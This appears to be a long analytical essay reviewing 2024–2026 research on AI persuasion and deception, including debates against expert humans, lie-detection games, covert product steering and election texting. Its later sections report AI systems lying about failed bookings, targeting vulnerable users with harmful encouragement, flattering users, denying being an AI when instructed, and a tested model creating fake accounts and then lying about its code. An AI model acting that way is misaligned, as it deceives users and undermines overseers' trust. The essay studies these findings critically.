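*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models directly with people, covering 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is not a detectable difference.

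The 12 results varied much more than chance would explain. In Hölbling and colleagues' analysis, the model, topic and format together seemed to explain most of the variation, and models did better in conversations than in single messages. Tadepalli thinks this is why newer studies, which use the best models in live conversation, find chatbots ahead. That may be right, but the analysis estimates six numbers from 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit the data too closely.

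In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered a general-purpose model, the largest Llama 3.1, in 100 debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five raters judging each debate. The model won 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants. Raters scored it higher than the human debaters on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but equally on most measures of substance, including evidence.

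### Four groups of human persuaders

The most demanding test so far is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute published in June and revised in November. It reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

The first three experiments measured changes of opinion on ten British policy positions, using the same 0–100 scale as the earlier studies. Participants exchanged typed messages for about 14 minutes with either a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The researchers instructed the persuading models to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier *Science* study.

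The researchers gave most of the human persuaders strong reasons to try hard:

| Human persuaders | Number | Pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion | Chatbots' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
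| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; the same prizes; about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 ordinary people who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also voted on which positions everyone would argue. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did no better than the tournament winners.

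An average could hide one exceptional person, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the chatbots. Their method pulls individual estimates toward the group's average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. But without that adjustment, only three of 318 estimates were significantly above the chatbots, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

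The chatbots were therefore superhuman at changing a stranger's stated opinion in a short typed conversation, meaning they were reliably better at it than the best people tested. They led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger with people who had disagreed at the start, perhaps because those who already agreed had less room to increase their agreement.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the chatbots

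For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the listener, and find out what the AI would have written at any point.

The debaters' messages became 19% longer and contained more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Compared with the chatbots in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind afterward. (The 4.6 in the table is smaller than 6.0 because it compares them with the chatbots' average over three experiments.)

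Slowing the chatbots had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a chatbot produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues made some chatbots wait about as long as a debater and write about as much. Delays were easy to impose, but the models kept missing their word limits, so the researchers reset the limit each day to correct the running average. If a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations and the goal was 51, its new limit would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45.

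The slowed chatbots tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Chatbots without these limits were 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed ones.

The experiment also barred everyone from copying and pasting, and persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a campaign worker with prepared answers could respond much faster than the debaters did. The results show what happens when a chatbot has to work at human speed, but not how well people would do with tools that let them send more.

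### Whether the number of claims explains the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead to information density. The ordinary chatbots made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation and the slowed ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variance in average effects. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 should help as much as going from 20 to 40. After accounting for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between chatbots and people.

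Listeners' ratings also fit this explanation. People rated a slowed chatbot about 12 points lower than an ordinary one on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. The gap was only about half as large for how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was.

But, as in the *Science* study, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims. Slowing a chatbot changed the speed and length of its messages along with the number of claims, and the researchers acknowledge that long, rapid messages may give listeners less chance to think of objections. Testing a chatbot that writes long messages with few facts would help to separate these explanations.

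The tie also fits the account poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they then made fewer than five. The slowed chatbots made about 12 and were no more persuasive, which suggests that the debaters persuaded more per claim. When the analysis includes the slowed chatbots, people are an estimated 1.4 points *more* persuasive than AI for a given number of claims, although the interval, from −0.1 to 3.0, just includes zero.

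Even if the number of claims does matter, the reason is unclear. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or listeners might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. The last explanation is much closer to manipulation than the others.

In a comment in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that the success of facts is "good news for human reasonableness". I would find this more convincing if the listeners had been able to tell good evidence from bad. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of accurate claims also predicted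 persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims. The listeners responded to what looked like evidence, which is reasonable only if they can usually trust the source.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Its human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

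The canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus compared with a non-political chat, and Claude raised them by 21.3%. Claude's lead was 14.7 percentage points (95% interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15 pence per person. The June version of the paper gave a lead of 10.8 points, which Clark reported in *Import AI 462*. Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and those who donated gave more.

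Another experiment suggests that getting people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. Only people who entered their name and email address on the petition site counted as having signed. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Neither study included human persuaders, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse than the chatbots.

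The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. This is weak evidence by itself, because with so few combinations the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The results for particular instructions are more informative. Chatbots told to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for those given other instructions, but they got no more signatures.

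In the second study, the same instruction came last of eight:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Increase in signatures |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 pp |
| Help the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Lead the person from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 pp |
| Give facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

One explanation is that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions moved mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from supporters who had not got around to signing and didn't need more facts to do so.

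Claude's effect on donations was about three times the canvassers', while the chatbots' effect on opinions was less than twice theirs. This is a problem for the idea that chatbots win by supplying more facts, which shouldn't help much with donations if facts do little to make people act. The people Claude talked to also rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire. The gaps were largest for making plans and building up commitments, which had both worked well for petitions.

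Claude may also have been better at those techniques. But as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge, people who have just given money may rate everything about the conversation more highly. They didn't run a slowed version of Claude in the donation experiment, which would have been the most direct way to find out whether volume mattered there.

### What remained after several months

In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of those from the opinion experiments responded, five to ten months after their conversations.

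| | Right after the conversation | Months later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (−1.1 to 1.9) |
| Chatbots' lead | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4) |

The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, while about 14% of the chatbots' effect remained. People from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

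Hackenburg and colleagues did not register the follow-up in advance, but the main result is clear enough that this probably doesn't matter much. They argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but politeness could still account for some of the 11 points that disappeared.

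A single conversation with a chatbot therefore has little long-term effect on opinion. The immediate effect could still matter if the conversation happens just before a vote or purchase, or if people have such conversations often.

### Paid strangers, typed messages and small stakes

As in the earlier experiments, participants were paid to stay for the conversation, this time about £12 an hour, and many took part more than once. The human persuaders were strangers to their listeners, whereas much real persuasion comes from friends, doctors and other people the listener already trusts.

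The chatbots and humans communicated only in text, which suits chatbots well. Canvassers and debaters might do better face to face, where they can use their voice and watch the listener's reactions. That might not close the gap, however, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text.

The stakes were also low. Signing a petition takes a minute, and participants could donate at most a £1 bonus they had just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that donations of less than a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary giving. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships, starting ideologies and shaping what societies pay attention to. By that standard, Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional,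 mainly because its effects in the world seem small.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. The experiments precisely measure a small part of persuasion, while Linch's estimate covers far more but rests largely on an overall impression. Both could be right, since a system can be superhuman at typed arguments with strangers and mediocre at most other ways of influencing people.

### Why general models succeeded

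Project Debater lost to a champion after seven years of specialized development. General-purpose chatbots instructed to use facts beat 56 elite debaters on average. This looks like strong evidence that persuasion in open conversation requires broad ability.

The comparison is poorly controlled, though. Project Debater gave speeches to an audience, while the chatbots typed to one person at a time and were built after several more years of progress in AI. Nobody has tested a purpose-built debater that uses current methods against the chatbots under the same conditions. The small Llama model became much more persuasive when a second model chose its replies, which suggests that specialized training would help.

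Speed also accounted for part of the chatbots' advantage in changing opinions, as it does for high-frequency traders. When held to human speed and length, the chatbots did no better than coached debaters, so there is little sign that they understood their listeners more deeply. Matching champions under those conditions is impressive but not superhuman.

But speed helps only if a system can produce something relevant. After about 16 hours of paid research on the issues, the coached debaters used fewer than five factual claims in a typical conversation, while the ordinary chatbots used 37 without any special preparation. A better test of whether a narrow system could do this would be a program that finds relevant facts very quickly and can do little else. Project Debater, which searched 400 million articles, was fairly close to that design, but it often failed to identify which facts were relevant.

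## Deception in conversation: lying, detecting lies and arguing for falsehoods

The chatbots that out-argued elite debaters were defending policies on which reasonable people disagree, so listeners who changed sides hadn't necessarily moved toward or away from the truth. Deception involves a fact that somebody gets wrong. A system may be good at lying, at noticing when people lie to it, or at persuading people of a falsehood, and it can have one of these abilities without the others, just as a good interrogator can be a bad liar.

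Nearly all the systems in these experiments are general-purpose language models. The exceptions are some small programs that detect lies, and these are better evidence of what narrow systems can do.

### Finding out what people hide

For *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used a conversation game to study how well models infer hidden facts. One player has a personal fact and instructions either to be honest about it or to lie. The other player has to infer the fact by talking to them. The Institute compared people with 35 models released from 2024 to 2026, across 5,060 conversations.

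Suppose a questioner asks players whether they have a sister, and half the players lie. A questioner who believes every answer will be right half the time, and so will one who believes none. To do better, the questioner has to judge whether each player is lying, and will be right about the sister exactly as often as that judgment is right.

People are bad at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, a standard work cited in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), found that they were right about 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Professionals such as police officers did no better than students. A machine could therefore detect lies better than the best people and still often be wrong.

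The Institute's boldest claim on the subject predates the newest of these models. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, described games with 16,000 people and concluded that AI systems are "superhuman" at extracting secret information. The published summary of the talk reported this as "AI systems beat humans at deception", which is a different ability. The two are hard to separate in these games, though, because participants had an incentive to withhold their information if their partner was an AI. A model could therefore succeed by asking clever questions or by deceiving participants into thinking it was a person.

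Asking good questions may also depend on broad knowledge, which is different from reading people well. If a player claims to have grown up in Lisbon, a model can ask about the trams, and a liar who has never been there will struggle to answer.

Narrow programs can detect lies to some extent. Researchers have long built classifiers that separate lies from truths using features of a text, such as style and word choice. According to *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, these sometimes outperform people, but rarely by enough for researchers to abandon human judgment. These classifiers can't hold a conversation, so their successes are evidence of narrow ability, though people are a low standard for comparison.

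### Chatbots as liars

Most of the evidence on how well models lie comes from party games in which some players have secret roles. In the video game Among Us, impostors secretly kill the other players, who try to identify them and vote them out. The paper *Among Us* tested 18 language models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception.

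Results from the board game The Chameleon were almost the reverse. Everyone except one player, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Players give clues to show that they know it, while the Chameleon tries to blend in and work it out. *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (Center for Autonomy, UT Austin, 2025) reports that models playing the Chameleon guessed the word about 87% of the time, largely because the models that knew it gave too much away.

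The games probably differ because lying is easier than giving a good clue. An impostor can just deny everything. If the secret word is "piano", the clue "keys" proves a player's innocence but also helps the Chameleon guess the word, and "nice" is too vague to prove anything. To give a good clue, a player has to predict how it will sound both to those who know the word and to the Chameleon, who doesn't. Keeping up a false role is also difficult. In Secret Hitler, a secret minority of "Fascists" tries to win the other players' trust. In tests, models playing Fascists failed to sustain their deception, and games were about 40% shorter than games among people.

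These tests mostly set models against models, but in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), human players questioned two AI agents, knowing that exactly one had permission to deceive. Players identified that agent in 56.6% of 415 sessions. That is better than chance, but choosing between two suspects is easier than judging one alone. Under the usual statistical model of such choices, 56.6% corresponds to about 55% for a single suspect, so these models seem to have been about as hard to catch as human liars.

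A model's willingness to deceive is separate from its skill at deceiving. The AI Security Institute also tests willingness, using *RealityTest*, which measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 admitted it close to 90% of the time in one test, but under 5% after researchers added a single instruction never to do so. The instruction is very unlikely to have taught the model any new skill, so the drop probably reflects a change in willingness.

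*Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one agent knows that a certain room is deadly and can warn three others or mislead them. Models from the same company behaved very differently. At least one uninformed agent entered the room in 94% of all runs, and this rate was about the same whether the informed agent was deceptive or honest, unless it fully disclosed the danger. A model that often deceives in this game is therefore not necessarily good at deception, since its victims would probably have entered anyway.

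### Steering people toward wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; first circulated with Schoenegger as lead author) compares machines with people at both honest and dishonest persuasion. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took it alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

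For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were promoting. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person | Difference (95% interval) |
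|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 pp (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 pp (5.9 to 14.8) |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy and earnings when it argued for right answers and lowered both when it argued for wrong ones. With five questions of each kind per quiz, its advantage over human persuaders would lead to about one extra wrong answer every two quizzes.

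Claude's lead over human persuaders was three times as large when it was deceiving people as when it was honest, but this may mostly reflect how much room it had to improve on them, rather than a special talent for deception. People followed honest human persuaders 85.1% of the time, so Claude could add at most 14.9 percentage points, and it added 23% of that. When arguing for wrong answers, it could have added 64.6 points but added only 16% of that.

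The human persuaders were ordinary participants recruited online, so outperforming them doesn't show that Claude is superhuman at persuasion. Claude also became less persuasive during the quiz, while the human persuaders did not, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to quiz takers discovering that Claude was unreliable. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 showed that results depended on the model. An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude was more persuasive because it expressed more conviction. In the political experiments, the number of factual claims seemed to explain the chatbots' lead, but a trivia question with two options leaves less room for a long list of facts.

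### Conspiracy theories in both directions

Chatbots can talk people out of false beliefs as well as into them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that such beliefs served emotional needs and that evidence would barely change them.

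*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive when they argue for the truth, since the truth has better evidence. GPT-4o discussed a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it, under instructions to argue either for or against the theory. A version without OpenAI's safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version had similar effects. People rated the chatbot more favorably when it promoted the conspiracy theory.

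So truth had no clear advantage when the chatbot could make things up. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and a later conversation correcting the false claims undid the new beliefs. These results suggest that truth's advantage comes more from the rules the persuader follows or from a chance to hear the other side than from listeners' ability to recognize a good argument.

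The two conspiracy studies aren't fully comparable, because people who already believe a theory may be harder to persuade than people who are unsure. In the quiz, people followed honest persuaders far more often than dishonest ones, but that doesn't show that truth has an advantage either, because many would have chosen the right answer without help. The quiz does show that feedback can protect people. Claude lost influence as its mistakes came to light, but someone who comes to believe that the moon landings were fake may never get such feedback.

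Developers could also train models to refuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* compared models from late 2025 with earlier ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control 15–20% of the time, up from about zero. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder.

### Advice with a hidden purpose

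A chatbot can mislead someone without arguing for a false claim, by recommending a product that benefits a company while appearing to give neutral advice. One experiment assigned 233 people to a neutral chatbot, a chatbot with a hidden incentive to promote a particular option, or a chatbot with both that incentive and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants asked for help with purchases and emotional problems such as conflicts, then rated the options.

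For purchases, the odds that people rated the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the ordinary manipulative chatbot as after neutral advice, and 8.0 times as high with the chatbot that used psychological tactics. If 20% of people preferred the promoted option after neutral advice, about 57% and 67% would prefer it after talking to these chatbots. For emotional problems, the odds were 5.5 and 5.7 times as high. Overall, there was no clear evidence that the tactics increased the chatbot's influence. The results suggest that covert influence doesn't require much psychological sophistication, although the choices were hypothetical and nobody tested a human adviser with the same hidden incentive.

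In a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues, about 2,000 people picked a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalog as sponsored. Search users chose a sponsored book about 22% of the time, hardly more than if they had ignored the promotion. People whose chatbot tried to persuade them chose one about 61% of the time. Most people didn't notice the steering, and labeling the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

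This is a large effect on a real choice, but the stakes were low. Someone with no strong preference among thousands of books loses little by taking the chatbot's suggestion, and a human bookseller given the same instructions might have done just as well.

### Deception that nobody requested

In all these persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbot which way to push. Training can also produce deception without any such instruction. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to win the approval of simulated users. Carroll had earlier studied the same kind of incentive in feed rankers. The training worked roughly as follows:

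1. Another language model played users who wanted, for example, therapy, advice or help with a booking.
2. The chatbot talked with each user, who then rated the conversation.
3. The ratings served as the reward for reinforcement learning.

The chatbots learned to do harmful things that raised their ratings. When a booking failed because of a technical fault, they claimed it had succeeded, since users gave their ratings before finding out. In the therapy conversations, they encouraged some users' destructive habits, such as taking drugs.

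Williams and colleagues found that chatbots trained to win users' approval learned to target susceptible users with harmful encouragement, even when only 2% of users were susceptible. Suppose 2 users in 100 are susceptible, honest advice gets an average approval of 0.6 from everybody, and harmful encouragement gets 0.9 from the susceptible users and 0.1 from the rest. Total approval is 60 if everyone gets honest advice, 11.6 if everyone gets encouragement, and 60.6 if only the two susceptible users get encouragement. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly see good advice.

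Adding safety training or using another model to filter out bad conversations helped remove the behavior in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. Byrd's trading programs may have responded similarly to a spoofing detector.

The users were simulated, and their ratings may have been easier to exploit than those of real people. But OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised poor ideas and endorsed users' doubts and anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It later said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with users. Some expert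 testers had felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery.

The episode supports the basic argument of Williams and colleagues that rewarding approval can produce behavior that users like but that is bad for them. It doesn't show the targeting of particular users, because GPT-4o flattered people generally, which is partly why the problem became public so quickly. A model that flattered only 2% of its users might have stayed in use much longer.

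A case from the summer of 2026 looks more deliberate. While the AI Security Institute was testing its hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote malicious code and created fake accounts to urge a software developer to accept it. Semafor reports that the model then lied, claiming the code was an innocent mistake. The testers had asked it to solve a hacking challenge but had not authorized it to deceive real people.

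### Whether deception requires intention

Gausen defines deception as the ability to "deliberately and strategically misinform a user". Taken strictly, this definition excludes most of the systems described here, since the experiments didn't measure intent. Training preserved the false booking confirmations because users rated them highly, which can explain them without assuming intent. It also makes them deception on the functional account, like calculated bluffs in Stratego. A model can also target susceptible users without understanding other minds. It only needs to associate certain conversational cues with higher ratings for certain replies.

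The Mythos case is harder to explain this way because the fake accounts and the later excuse both served the same plan, but the model may have been imitating stories about hackers, as o3 may have imitated schemers in its Diplomacy diary. The case is also a single alarming anecdote. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied heavily on striking anecdotes and credited the animals with too many human traits.

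Better evidence might come from inside the models. *Among Us* also tested "probes", simple classifiers that look at a model's internal activity instead of its words. The researchers trained them on examples in which a model was told to pretend to be dishonest. In quite different situations, the probes still consistently ranked a randomly chosen deceptive statement as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one over 95% of the time. A hoverfly has no comparable internal sign of deception, so the comparison with its stripes may understate what happens in a language model.

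But a model can register that a statement is false without aiming to mislead anyone, as an actor does on stage. The researchers also found two internal features that indicated deception well, but changing them did not make the model lie less, so they may have been signs of deception rather than causes. A more direct test of whether a model tracks other minds would change only what the listener knows. If the model lied to listeners who couldn't check the claim but not to those who could, its behavior would depend on the listener's knowledge. Giving clues in The Chameleon similarly requires tracking what other players know, and the models did it badly.

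## Persuasion over weeks and outside the laboratory

In nearly all the experiments with persuasive chatbots, researchers paid people to talk. A political campaign has to interrupt people who are doing something else, and most of them will ignore it. Its total influence is roughly

people changed = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Experiments with paid participants measure the effect of a conversation and sometimes how long it lasts, but nearly everyone in them engages.

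### One vote for every 2,300 people reached

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, provide figures for the whole calculation. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, or about 0.88%. In a separate survey experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points, or 38% of the original effect, five weeks later. If the advertisement reached 130 million American adults, the result would be

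130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.13 × 0.38 ≈ 57,000 votes

This is one vote for every 2,300 people reached. A chatbot twice as persuasive would win twice as many votes, but even one that permanently converted everybody it talked to would win over fewer than 1% of the people who saw the advertisement. The estimate is probably too high, because the survey participants seemed more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta.

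Chen and colleagues also compared the cost of winning a vote with a chatbot and with an ordinary video advertisement:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

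The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on one assumption. Chatbots and videos were about equally persuasive in the survey experiments, but Chen and colleagues assumed that in the real world the chatbot would keep its whole effect and the video would keep only 1% of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14%. Using the median, a vote won by video would cost about $7, and a vote won by chatbot would cost more. The cheapest chatbot method is also hard to expand because the survey platform has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes.

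Chatbots have improved since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. This improvement increases the effect of each conversation, but it doesn't make people more likely to start one.

### Experiments during three elections

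People are harder to persuade about election candidates than about college fees. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the leading candidates before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 Americans, in which about six minutes with a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale. According to Brewminate, a chatbot supporting Trump moved Harris voters by a little over two points, while the effects in Canada and Poland averaged about ten. A smaller American experiment on legalizing psychedelics had an effect of roughly 10 to 14 points.

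The American results suggest that chatbots have less effect when people already know the candidates well and have chosen a side. Tadepalli notes that the effects in these elections were still several times larger than those of typical political advertisements. Accuracy was a problem here too. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) quotes a warning from the research that even accurate claims can "mislead by omission".

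These experiments took place during real campaigns, but the researchers assigned people to the conversations. The results show that a chatbot can sway some voters during an election season, but not how many voters would choose to talk to one.

### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested GPT-4o on people who didn't know about the experiment. Its replies appeared under anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Linch reports that these accounts were better at changing people's minds than 98% of the forum's real users.

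OpenAI's own tests had placed GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile on a similar task. But OpenAI had paid contractors to rate how persuasive the arguments were. Chen and colleagues criticize this method, pointing out that such ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument changes anyone's mind. The two percentiles therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o performed below its ability in OpenAI's tests.

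The accounts also lied about who they were, claiming to be a rape victim, a trauma counselor who specialized in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, and some may have confided in the fake counselor. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

Linch agrees that the test was unethical and unfair but thinks this made it more realistic, because people who use AI to cause harm will lie too. This is a good point about the danger, but the lying makes it harder to compare the AI's skill with that of humans. Most of the forum's users presumably argued as themselves, and a person willing to invent a suitable life story for every argument might also have reached the 98th percentile. The AI also didn't have to win people's attention, since the forum's users ask for replies and have said that they are open to changing their minds.

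### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first big test of these tools after chatbots beat expert persuaders in experiments. Campaigns used AI to make advertisements and to hold conversations with voters by text message.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified AI advertisements through disclaimers, news reports and telltale visuals. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) listed at least 164 advertisements made or enhanced with AI by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) gives a count of 220 by mid-October. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that spending was close to zero in the previous election cycle and that over 70% of AI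 campaign videos carried no disclosure. Tadepalli puts final spending at $187 million or more.

That is less than 3% of the total, since Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports more than $7 billion of advertising for the whole cycle. It is also weak evidence about persuasive AI. A video with an AI-generated picture of an opponent reaches everyone in the same form and can't answer an objection, so it doesn't do what chatbots did well in the experiments.

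Text messages are a better test of persuasion outside the laboratory. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that campaigns load with approved material. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI".

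Very few voters replied. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters responded, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. In a Wisconsin court race, a group sent texts supporting Chris Taylor to more than 1.1 million undecided voters and told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 had responded, or about 0.9%. In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at one texting firm put the response rate at 5–10%, but also said that 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000–30,000 conversations, or about 1%. Both rates could be true if the firm texted each person several times.

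Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 1.7% respond. If those 17,000 conversations had the lasting effect of 5 points that Chen and colleagues found, the campaign would gain 850 votes. If only the 15% who stayed for a long conversation were affected, it would gain about 130. Either gain could decide a very close local race but little else. The response rate would be more informative if compared with the rate for texts from human volunteers, whom voters may ignore just as often.

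### What the polling errors can show

Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, the side that used them most should have done better than its polls predicted. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-made advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

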